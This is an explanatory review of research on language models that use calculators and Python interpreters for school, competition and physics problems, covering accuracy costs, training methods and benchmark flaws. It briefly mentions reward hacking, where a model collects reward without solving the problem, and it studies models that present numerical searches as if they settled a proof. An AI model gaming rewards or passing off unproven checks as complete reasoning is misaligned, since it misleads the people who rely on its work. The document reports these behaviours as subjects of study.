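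There were already signs in 2022 that the advantage would shrink. When Codex generated 40 solutions to each question and the most common answer was taken, chain of thought scored 78.0%, while programs scored 80.4% in Gao and colleagues' tests and 80.0% in Chen and colleagues' tests. Random arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong answers, so voting removes many of them without an interpreter. Using programs also required a model that could write them. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI text model, programs scored 8.6% and chain of thought 26.5%.

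### A calculator in 2026

A tool can't improve an answer that is already right, so its benefit on a task can't exceed the share of the task that the model gets wrong without it (Wu, Lee and colleagues, *To Call or Not to Call*, 2026). Without a tool, Codex got a third of GSM8K wrong, GPT-4 got 8% wrong, and many later models get less wrong.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, measured the effect of a calculator when there is so little left to gain. They tested Alibaba's open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, which have about 4 and 32 billion adjustable numbers, and OpenAI's small commercial model GPT-4.1-mini. Each model was given 500 GSM8K problems in five versions and solved each version once by chain of thought and once with a calculator.

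One version was the original problem. In the other four, GPT-4o-mini, another small OpenAI model, had added sentences around it. In a typical original, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The added text consisted of general remarks about sales, restatements of the same facts, similar events involving other people, or vague rumours about Natalia's sales. The instructions ruled out new numbers, so the added text could distract a model but gave it no false figures to calculate with.

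All three models did worse with the calculator. Over the five versions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 76.6% with it and 90.7% without, Qwen3-32B 75.8% and 91.4%, and Qwen3-4B 52.1% and 85.4%. The distracting text hardly matters to this result, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a finding about such text. On the original problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 75.4% with the calculator and 93.2% without, a gap of 17.8 points. On the four padded versions, the average gap was 13.2 points. Padding slightly reduced chain-of-thought accuracy and barely changed accuracy with the calculator.

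### Where the points went

To find the source of the loss, Zhang and colleagues moved from chain of thought to full tool use one change at a time. The scores are for GPT-4.1-mini.

1. **Plain chain of thought.** The model reasons in writing and has no tool. It scores 90.72%.
2. **Tool format, no tool.** The prompt follows the style that developers use for tool calls, but the model can't call anything. It scores 86.76%. The difference of −3.96 points is the format cost.
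3. **Dummy tool.** The model can call the calculator, but the reply is a placeholder with no useful result. It scores 48.84%. The difference of −37.92 points is the protocol cost, the loss from going through the procedure of calling a tool and reading its reply.
4. **Working calculator.** The calls return correct results. The model scores 76.60%. The difference of +27.76 points is the gain from computation.

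The three differences add up to the whole gap of −14.12 points. Zhang and colleagues call the loss that comes with the procedure the "tool-use tax".

| | Format cost | Protocol cost | Gain from computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |

The two large numbers in each row need careful interpretation because both depend on the dummy tool. The prompt for tool use told the model to call the calculator for all arithmetic and do none in its head. If the dummy condition also used this prompt, as the design implies, a model that obeyed could not do any arithmetic. Part of the 37.92-point loss would then come from taking away the model's ability to do arithmetic, and part of the 27.76-point gain from the working calculator restoring it. The net change,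 −10.16 points, is a safer measure because it compares the second condition with the fourth and leaves out the dummy. On that reading, access to a working calculator lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by about 10 points, and the format lowered it by another 4.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the calculator added to what each model could already do by counting the cases that a model got right with the working calculator and wrong with the dummy. GPT-4.1-mini had 780 such cases. It also solved 744 of them with chain of thought, an overlap of 95.4%, so the calculator was essential in only 36 of 2,500 cases. The overlap was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 89.6% for Qwen3-4B.

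The full count for GPT-4.1-mini, calculated from the published percentages, is just as lopsided. With the calculator, the model solved about 55 cases that it had missed using chain of thought, but failed on about 408 that it had solved that way.

### Why calling a calculator cost so much

The most likely cause of these losses is that the models reasoned less in writing when they had the calculator. Its arithmetic was correct, so arithmetic errors don't explain them. Both prompts asked for an answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. The chain-of-thought prompt put the step-by-step calculation in the first field and the answer in the last. The calculator prompt put the answer before a brief explanation, so the explanation couldn't influence the answer.

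The number of calls also supports this. Qwen3-32B called the calculator an average of 1.05 times per problem and GPT-4.1-mini 1.45 times, although every problem takes at least two steps. The models must often have put the whole calculation into one expression, which lowered Codex's score from 72.0% to 47.8% in the 2022 experiment. The most common failure Zhang and colleagues found was too few successful calculator steps to complete the solution.

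Other experiments support this explanation. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 hard competition problems. The model solved 60% when it could write freely and 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because it filled in the fields of the call without reasoning first. When it could reason in one turn and submit in the next, it scored 59%. When the function was optional, the model did not use it on 92 of the 100 problems and scored 57%.

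Format alone seems to matter less on easy problems, though the evidence is mixed. In Fan's tests, a detailed JSON format changed the GSM8K scores of four models by at most 4 points. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) reports a much larger loss for a Llama model, from 82.3% to 51.8%, but only 64.7% of that model's answers followed the JSON format. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared ten models and found that structured output lowers the accuracy of most open models but has little effect on recent closed ones. Letting a model reason before it formats its answer recovers most of the loss. The losses from formatting in Zhang and colleagues' table fit this pattern only partly. The open model Qwen3-32B lost far more than the closed GPT-4.1-mini, but the smaller open model Qwen3-4B lost almost nothing.

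To test whether better computation would close the gap, one further condition had the calculator return the correct final answer to the problem, whatever the model asked it to calculate. Both Qwen models rose above their chain-of-thought scores, to 89.2% and 93.4%, but GPT-4.1-mini reached only 82.2%, still 8.5 points below chain of thought. Some of its errors may come from the design. A model that calls the calculator for an intermediate step receives the final answer instead, and may keep calculating with it because it doesn't recognise it as the answer. GPT-4.1-mini's lowest score in this condition, 76.4%, was on the version padded with restatements, where it also made the most calls (2.15 per problem).

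### Two experiments, two bottlenecks

The results from 2022 and 2026 are compatible. Codex usually set up the right calculation but often got the arithmetic wrong, so exact execution removed a common source of error. GPT-4.1-mini is accurate enough with small numbers that the interpreter mostly replaced calculations the model would have got right anyway. Any accuracy lost by using the interpreter therefore outweighed the small gain.

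The tools also differed. A Python program names each quantity and works through the story line by line, so Codex reasoned as it wrote the code, whereas a calculator call contains only an expression. Codex also wrote its whole program without stopping to read a reply. Some of the loss might have disappeared if Zhang and colleagues had given their models Python, but they did not test this.

Arithmetic also becomes a bottleneck again when the numbers grow. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on GSM8K problems with wider ranges of numbers and found that arithmetic errors rise steadily with the size of the numbers. Stronger models are more accurate, but the long numbers in Ni's tests still lowered the scores of the leading models of 2026 by up to 36 points. Wu and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-5.5, a calculator on GSM-Hard. It corrected some wrong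 answers for every model but also made some right answers wrong.

### Limits of the 2026 result

Zhang and colleagues tested two open models and a small commercial one, so their results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 handle tools. The closest evidence comes from *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, in which Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) let a wider range of models decide whether to use tools on GSM8K. They first ran each model eight times on each problem without tools, then separated the problems it solved at least half the time from the rest.

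| Model | Problems it usually solved, without tools | With tools | Problems it usually failed, without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 11.9% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% | 94.2% | 9.0% | 20.1% |

Some of the apparent harm from tools on easy problems, and some of the apparent help on hard ones, comes from how the problems were sorted. A model that was lucky in its eight attempts at a problem will tend to do worse the next time, with or without a tool, and one that was unlucky will tend to do better. Small changes such as GPT-5.2's could be mostly due to luck, especially since it called a tool on only about one in ten easy problems. Gemini's gain of 51 points on hard problems is probably too large for luck to explain, so tools can still help a strong model a great deal on the problems it finds difficult.

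The single prompting set-up is a more serious limit. Zhang and colleagues compared a prompt that asks for written reasoning first with one that asks for tool calls and then the answer, so their results don't separate the effect of the calculator from that of the order. The gap might have been much smaller if the prompt had asked for a written plan before the first call. The loss from using tools also varies by task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the same models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points with tools.

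Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the loss with a small classifier called G-STEP. They trained it on half of the questions, using the cases where chain of thought had succeeded and the calculator had failed. When the model is about to answer, the classifier estimates the probability that another step would help. If it is at least 5%, the software prompts the model to check its numbers and call the calculator again. A second version prompts the model to explain in words what it needs to calculate before it makes the next call.

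On the other half of the questions, the first version raised Qwen3-4B from 50.6% to 69.1%, and the version with written reasoning raised it to 74.9%. Qwen3-32B went from 73.3% to 77.4% at best, and GPT-4.1-mini gained less than one point. All three models still did better with plain chain of thought and no calculator. Qwen3-4B, which gained the most from the calculator, scored 82.6% without it.

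## Advanced mathematics and physics problems solved with Python

Competition problems give an interpreter more to do than school problems, because solving them may take a search through thousands of cases or pages of algebra. A common test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year, split across two papers, for strong US high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. Developers now also train models to use the interpreter, rather than only prompting them to.

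### Examples first, then rewards

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage training method that starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with about 32 billion parameters.

In the first stage, the team took written solutions to mathematics problems and automatically replaced the hand calculations with Python code and its output. They dropped every rewritten solution with a faulty format or a wrong final answer, then trained the model to imitate the rest.

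In the second stage the model tries problems itself, running code as it goes. The reward of 1 or −1 depends only on the final answer, partly to limit reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the reward without solving the problem. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. For each token, the method (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) tries to increase

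min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

Here r is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. The advantage A measures how much better the attempt did than expected. The clip function holds r within a narrow band around 1, so a single lucky attempt can't change the model much in one step. Several later projects use a variant called GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem and sets A to each attempt's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes get A = 1.73 and the failures get A = −0.58.

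Each attempt includes interpreter output that the model didn't write. Feng and colleagues masked this output, meaning they left its tokens out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Otherwise training would push the model to predict what Python prints, which would mean doing the arithmetic itself instead of leaving it to the interpreter. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *VERLTOOL* that training on tokens from outside the model can destabilise learning. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* that masking made their training runs much less likely to collapse.

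### Scores before and after training

The table gives AIME 2024 scores for five starting models. The first row comes from Feng and colleagues, the next three from a 2026 follow-up by Payoungkhamdee and colleagues, and the last from Li and colleagues. Each problem is worth 3.3 points.

| Starting model | Before training | After examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 40.9% | 67.0% |
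| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% | 40.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 7.1% | 15.8% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.8% | 30.6% | 43.1% |

Most of the gain came during reinforcement learning, which also improves models that have no tools, so Feng and colleagues trained a second copy of their model in the same two stages using only text. It reached 40.0% after 1,080 training steps, while the version with Python reached 67.0% after 400. On AIME 2025, the text-only version scored 36.7% and the version with Python scored 49.3%. The interpreter also shortened the average response during reinforcement learning, from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000.

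One of their examples asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 when any one of its digits is changed to 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked through remainders in writing and settled on 5624. That number has the required property, but so does 5694, because 2 and 9 leave the same remainder when divided by 7. After training, the model wrote a program that tried the possible digits and found 5694, so Python corrected a missed case rather than an arithmetic error.

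Training on the supervised examples can lower a model's scores. Qwen3-8B already wrote long chains of thought, and after learning to imitate the examples it wrote much shorter ones and scored 3 points lower on AIME 2024 and about 11 points lower on AIME 2025. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also tried examples that showed more checking, backtracking and working backwards from the goal. These raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's final AIME 2024 score from 32.5% to 40.0% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 67.5% to 58.8%.

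The interpreter adds less when the starting model already reasons well. Feng and colleagues applied their method to a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and reached 72.5% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on AIME 2025. Li and colleagues reported 72.9% and 59.0% for the starting model without tools. The settings differed, so the small deficit may not be meaningful, but there is no sign of a gain. The 43.1% with Python in the last row of the table needs similar caution, because another 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning without any tool, scored 40.0%, only about one problem fewer.

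### What an interpreter makes possible

Lin and Xu (2025) tried to explain the gains mathematically in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. They start from an earlier theorem that, for models without tools, reinforcement learning can change the probability of a solution but can't produce one to which the starting model gives zero probability. They then define a model's empirical support as all solutions with a probability of at least some small number ε, and set out to prove that an interpreter enlarges this set.

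Suppose a solution requires the value H(x), where H assigns every input a random string of m bits. A model with access to H looks the value up. A model without it has to guess, so

probability without the tool = probability with the tool × 2^−m

For m = 256, the factor is about 10^−77. For any ε between the two probabilities, the solution is in one model's support but not the other's.

This proof covers an idealised case, since practical functions of this kind, such as SHA-256, follow published steps that a model could in principle carry out in writing. Lin and Xu's second argument is more realistic because it accounts for the length of that writing. As in the search for an exponent, a short loop can check any number of cases, while a written check gets longer with each case. So for any fixed token limit, there are searches that a model can program but not write out.

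Both arguments show only that the model can find a solution, not that it will. In practice, a calculator lowered scores on school problems, although Lin and Xu also argue that adding an interpreter does no harm because the model can always ignore it.

### Python on hard and abstract problems

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 problems to use Python, then tested it on both AIME papers and on Omni-MATH-512, which contains 512 very hard competition problems. They sampled many answers to each problem and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would be correct.

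| Test | 1 attempt, text only | 1 attempt, Python | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

With 256 attempts, 15.4% of the Omni-MATH-512 problems were solvable only with Python and 1.8% only without it. The text-only model was apparently Qwen3-8B as released, so some of the difference may come from the Python model's extra training. Test settings also matter, since Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 here but 43.8% in Payoungkhamdee and colleagues' tests.

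Lin and Xu tested whether Python helps only on problems where a program can try every case. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH-512 problem from 1 (no computation can solve it) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it directly). The model with Python had its largest lead on problems rated 4 or 5, but it was still about 9 points ahead after 256 attempts on those rated 2.5 or lower. The ratings come from a single language model, and the scoring is based only on the final answer, so a correct guess that the model tested on a few numbers counts as much as a derivation. Even so, the result is hard to explain if Python only speeds up sums and searches.

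Lin and Xu found three ways in which their model used the interpreter, and illustrated each with a transcript.

**Turning the problem into an algorithm.** A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and fits in a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. The model wrote x for a/(a + b) and derived the condition

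m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

Its program then checked, for each of the 10,000 pairs, whether the left side minus π changes sign as x varies. A sign change shows that a solution exists, and the program counted 940 such pairs. A short argument gives the same number, though the model didn't need it once it had the equation. The polygon exists exactly when one of the two numbers is at most 5 and the other at least 7, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 pairs.

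**Exploring and testing a conjecture.** Another problem is to find the largest λ such that, for any positive p, q, r and s, at least one of two cubic equations with these coefficients has a solution a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model tried p = q = r = s = 1 by hand and got a ratio |b|/|a| of √3. It then used Python to solve several other cases and found ratios of about 5.8 and 4.9 and one that was practically infinite. √3 still looked like the smallest, so the model stopped searching and attempted a proof. The answer is right, but the proof treats a term that can be negative as positive, and grading only the answer can't reveal this error.

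In a geometry problem about a triangle and the centre of the circle through its corners, the model chose coordinates, worked out the position of each corner in writing, and left the remaining vector calculations to Python. This resembles the calculator use in school problems, but here a single slip in a long chain of square roots and fractions would have made the answer wrong.

### Writing code and running it

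A model that plans its solution as a program might reason better even if nobody runs the program. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two effects on 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and scheduling-type optimization. Six models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved each problem in three ways:

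1. The model reasoned in words and gave an answer. It was right 17.2% of the time.
2. The model wrote a program and worked out in its own text what the program would return. It was right 17.4% of the time.
3. Python ran the program from the second method. The result was right 48.8% of the time.

The first two scores are statistically indistinguishable, so on these tasks the whole gain came from running the code. In 33.1% of cases, Python was right and the model's own simulation was wrong, while the reverse happened in 1.6%. Python's advantage grew as the tasks became harder. An earlier test with Codex on school problems had similar results. But the tasks in this experiment all have known algorithms, so it can't show whether writing code helps a model find an approach when none is obvious.

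### Late, needless and mismatched calls

Even a model that writes good code may call the interpreter at the wrong moment. When Li and colleagues added a sentence to the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that proposed using several Python calls, the share of problems on which it wrote code rose from 50% to 90%. But the model still often did long calculations in words first, using Python only to confirm them, and often rechecked Python's results by hand.

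The team inserted remarks by hand into solutions to 30 old AIME problems wherever these habits appeared, such as that Python would simplify a tedious step or that its arithmetic needed no checking. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the edited solutions, then trained it again on its own correct solutions to more problems, leaving out any that showed either habit. The final model used code for checking about half the time, compared with more than two thirds for a model trained without the remarks. It matched the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model without tools, using about 7,000 tokens instead of 14,000. Across five tests it averaged 81.3%, against 81.8% for the model trained without the remarks, so the benefit was mainly efficiency.

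Lin and Xu tried to make models call the Python interpreter earlier by adding a small reward bonus for correct answers that used code early. When every attempt in a GRPO group is correct, subtracting the mean removes the reward for correctness and leaves only differences in the bonus, which dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies. This penalised about half of the correct answers, and training collapsed. Adding a capped bonus directly to the advantage instead solved the problem. The first call moved from about token 4,000 to token 1,000, and calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on AIME 2025 didn't measurably change, which suggests that late calls are more a symptom of inefficient reasoning than a cause of wrong answers.

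Choosing the wrong kind of program can make a solution fail. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2025) distinguishes between using code for single calculations inside a written argument and expressing the whole problem as a program. For 1000!/(800! × 2!), a program that computed the factorials and divided them crashed, because Python's ordinary division returns a floating-point number and the result, with about 590 digits, is too large for that format. Cancelling 800! in the written argument first left a product that Python could multiply exactly, though Python's whole-number division would also have worked. For the first ten-digit prime in the decimals of π, a model that fetched and tested digits call by call ran out of space, while a loop that tested each run of ten digits in turn found 5926535897.

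Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on both styles and then on a stronger model's choice between them. On AIME 2024, the share of answers that contained code and were correct rose from 6.6% to 26.7%, a large gain from a very low base. They present a rise from 26.7% to 50.0% as the gain in accuracy, but their results table shows that these are the shares of answers containing runnable code.

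### Research physics

Research problems test whether Python still helps when the hard part is setting up the calculation. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2025) collects 71 unpublished problems from more than 50 physicists, each roughly a warm-up project for a new graduate student. The answers are numbers, formulas or Python functions that are hard to guess. In the one problem with a public solution, the model has to calculate how accurate the final state of a small error-detecting quantum circuit is if each two-qubit gate fails with probability p. The circuit has five such gates, and each can fail in 15 ways or not at all, so a program can go through all 1,048,576 combinations. But the model first has to work out which errors the circuit detects and which of the others affect the final state.

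OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted the other 70 problems five times each, at a high reasoning setting. It solved 5.7% of attempts without tools (20 of 350), 10.6% with Python (37 of 350) and 12.6% with Python and web search. Zhu and colleagues also split the problems into smaller steps, and on these the score rose from 15.3% to 20.0%. They concluded that coding tools help but don't overcome the models' basic difficulties with reasoning.

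A year later, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the low scores in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. They had specialists review 56 of the 70 problems, and the specialists found errors in 21, mostly missing assumptions or unclear conventions. One problem is to find the lowest energy of a magnetic model to three decimal places, but it doesn't specify which of two common definitions of spin to use, and the two energies differ by a factor of four. An interpreter can compute either energy precisely but can't determine which definition the problem's writer meant.

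The reviewers repaired 19 of the faulty problems and dropped two, leaving 54. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 87.5% on these, compared with 32.3% on the original 70. Faulty questions account for only a small part of the difference, since the model scored 82.6% on all 56 reviewed problems before any repairs under Ansari and colleagues' procedure. The official answers are private, so the reviewers derived their own and had a language model compare them with the submitted ones, while the original score came from the benchmark's automatic grader. Anthropic separately corrected 31 of the problem statements and reported 88.4% for its Claude Fable 5.1.

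GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools in the corrected runs, but tools can't explain the whole rise, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had none and still went from 17.7% to 54.6%. Ansari and colleagues didn't run any model on the repaired problems both with and without Python, so GPT-5's gain of about 5 points in 2025 remains the cleanest comparison. Both of its scores came from the same questions and grader, which makes the direction of the effect credible. Its size is less certain, because faulty questions or a grader that rejects correct answers would hide successes in both conditions.

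Python can do little to raise scores on easier physics problems. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 90% and 95% on the corrected versions of three tests drawn from exercises, examinations and olympiad-style problems.

The remaining errors on the harder tests are often ones that Python can't prevent. In one problem about particle diagrams, GPT-5.6 Sol had tools and correctly found the three factors 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. In one of the CritPt problems, where the model also had tools, all four attempts left out the complex phase that the question allowed certain parameters to have, which could change the sign of the result.

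## Numerical checks offered in place of proof

Python can return a correct number without showing that a claim is true. Take the equation

3987^12 + 4365^12 = 4472^12

The television writer David X. Cohen found it with a computer program for an episode of *The Simpsons*, as Scientific American reports. If it held, it would refute Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, so the equation must be false. A model that tests it in Python can get either answer:

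```python
import math
left = 3987**12 + 4365**12
right = 4472**12
print(math.isclose(left, right))      # True
print(left == right)                  # False
```

Each side has 44 digits, and the first ten are the same. The left side is larger by about 1.2 × 10^33, or two parts in a hundred billion. The proposal that added `isclose` to Python set its default tolerance at one part in a billion, fifty times this gap, so the function treats the two sides as equal. The tolerance is meant to allow for small rounding errors in floating-point numbers, which exact integer arithmetic doesn't have. A ten-digit pocket calculator also shows the two sides as equal. Checking the last digit doesn't help either, because both sides end in 6, as Sondow and Sondow (2013) point out.

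The exact comparison in the last line of the code shows that 3987¹² + 4365¹² does not equal 4472¹². University of North Texas' *February 2014 Solution* (2014) proves this without large numbers. Both 3987 and 4365 are divisible by 3, so their twelfth powers are too, and so is the sum. 4472 is not divisible by 3, and neither is any power of it, so the two sides can't be equal. The same argument works for every exponent, whereas a program that compares the two sides would have to try the exponents one at a time and would never finish.

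### Searches that stop somewhere

When a problem involves infinitely many cases, a program can test only some of them. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a search that stopped there would find no exception, but n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied language models that treat a numerical search as if it settled the question. They call this tool-induced myopia. A model with a Python interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute and leaves out the argument that the problem requires. The code runs without errors, and the final answer is often right. A model that uses Python to evaluate a determinant but also gives the derivation that the result belongs to is not myopic in this sense.

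In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. It found the set from 6 to 11 by hand, since 6·9 + 7·8 = 10·11. It then wrote a script to try all 15 ways of pairing the numbers for each starting number up to some limit. The script also found the sets from 1 to 6 and from 2 to 7. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave the three sets as its answer.

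The answer is correct, and the model was one step away from a proof. Let n be the smallest of the six numbers. The largest product of any pair is (n + 4)(n + 5), and the smallest sum of the products of two separate pairs is n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The sum exceeds the product by n² − 3n − 18, or (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive whenever n is greater than 6. So only sets that start at 1 to 6 can work, and Python can check all 270 equations, 45 for each starting number. The model had already derived n² − 3n − 18 = 0 for one pairing, but used it only to find n = 6.

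OpenAI's o4-mini left a similar gap in a problem about a "lame king", a chess piece that moves like a king but never within its column. The task is to find the most squares of a 7 × 7 board it can visit without returning to one. The model correctly answered 43, but for the upper limit it only mentioned a "sharper" counting argument that it never gave. The missing argument is that every move takes the king into a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns have 21 squares, so it can visit at most 22 squares in the odd columns, or 43 in total.

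### The PYMATH experiment

To measure the habit, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. GPT-5 picked them from about 3,500 candidates. The team used 1,000 of the problems for testing and kept the rest for training. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted each test problem with and without their company's Python tool, which they could call when they chose.

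The team used four measures:

- The share of final answers that were correct.
- The share of missing steps. GPT-5 split a reference solution into small steps and listed those that the model's solution lacked.
- Preference. GPT-5 saw two solutions by the same model, one written with Python and one without, in random order. It scored each from 0 to 5 for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic, and the lower average won.
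- The step score. A smaller model, trained on about 800,000 annotated steps of mathematics, judged whether the steps were sound.

Only solutions with correct final answers counted towards the three measures of reasoning. Each table cell gives the result without Python, then with it, in percent.

| Model | Correct answers | Missing steps | Preferred by GPT-5 | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
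| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 54.4 → 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 56.0 → 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 52.7 → 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 54.6 → 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
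| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 52.4 → 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, Python raised accuracy by 5.5 points and made all three measures of reasoning slightly worse. More than four fifths of the gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models gained 1.3 points on average.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also report that models without tools win the comparisons "up to 41.5% more often". This figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions won 58.6% of the time without Python and 41.4% with it. The 41.5% is the relative difference between these win rates (58.6 / 41.4 ≈ 1.415), and the absolute gap is 17.2 percentage points. *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a summary by Megagon Labs, the company behind the study, states that models without tools outperform the others by up to 41.5%, which is easy to misread as a difference in quality. By the same calculation, Claude Opus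 4 won 41.9% more often with Python than without.

### More calls and different errors

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the solutions by number of tool calls: up to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. For most models, GPT-5's preference for the version without Python grew with the number of calls. The share of missing steps generally rose too, and the step score usually fell. Some of these trends reversed in the top group, which contained few solutions. The length and complexity of the code had no statistically significant relation to the share of missing steps.

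When GPT-5 classified the mistakes, arithmetic errors were rarer with Python, but errors of logic, unjustified assumptions and poor strategies were more common in nearly every model. Fewer solutions were free of errors with Python.

Two of the researchers then read 70 solutions, ten per model, and found tool-induced myopia in 38 of them (54.3%). This figure is a poor guide to how common the habit is, because the team had picked suspicious cases. It started with solutions that had a correct answer, had lost the comparison with the version without Python and contained steps that the scoring model flagged, then took the ten with the most missing steps for each model. The weaker models' solutions often marked the change of method with phrases such as "one numerically finds", while GPT-5 tended to substitute program output for a derivation without comment.

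### How far to trust the measures

GPT-5 selected the problems, listed the missing steps, chose the better solutions and classified the errors, and it was also one of the seven models under test. A bias in GPT-5 against solutions that mention program output would therefore affect several of the results. The team checked its selection of problems on a sample of 40. Of the problems in the sample that GPT-5 classed as suitable, two human annotators both accepted 76.2%, so perhaps a quarter of PYMATH doesn't quite fit its description. The team reported no similar check of its preferences between solutions.

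Language models grade proofs imperfectly. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had two experts grade the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Choosing the better of two solutions may be easier than grading one, but these results are still a reason to doubt small differences such as 52.4% against 47.6%.

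Some evidence comes from human readers and doesn't depend on GPT-5. For the research group Epoch AI, fourteen mathematicians read 29 reasoning traces that OpenAI's older model o3-mini produced on very hard problems. Thirteen of the traces ended in a correct answer, and the model skipped part of the intended reasoning in a substantial minority of those. In one case it made a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. But the mathematicians did not compare traces with and without Python, so the interpreter may not be the cause. Training that rewards only the final answer, as in the methods for teaching models to use an interpreter, would also encourage models to skip proofs.

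The preference results for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 went the other way, and these were the models whose accuracy Python improved most. Perhaps a tool that helps a model solve a problem also improves the written solution. Yet Claude Opus 4 also had by far the largest fall in step score, so two measures of its reasoning conflict. The step score is itself doubtful. It ranks GPT-4.1-mini far above GPT-5, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring models struggle with long chains of reasoning.

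The share of missing steps was the only measure that got worse for all seven models, by between 0.7 and 5.0 points. It penalises valid solutions that take a different route from the reference. The scores with and without Python may also cover different sets of problems. With Python, o4-mini solved about 644 of the 1,000 test problems, compared with 451 without it, so if the team scored each version on all of its own correct answers, the version with Python was judged partly on harder problems.

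Problem difficulty could also explain part of the trend with tool calls. A model probably makes more calls on hard problems, which tend to have long reference solutions with more steps to miss. The share of missing steps could therefore rise with the number of calls even if the calls did no harm. This affects the preference comparison less, because both solutions address the same problem. Limiting the number of calls on a fixed set of problems would separate the two explanations, but the team did not try this.

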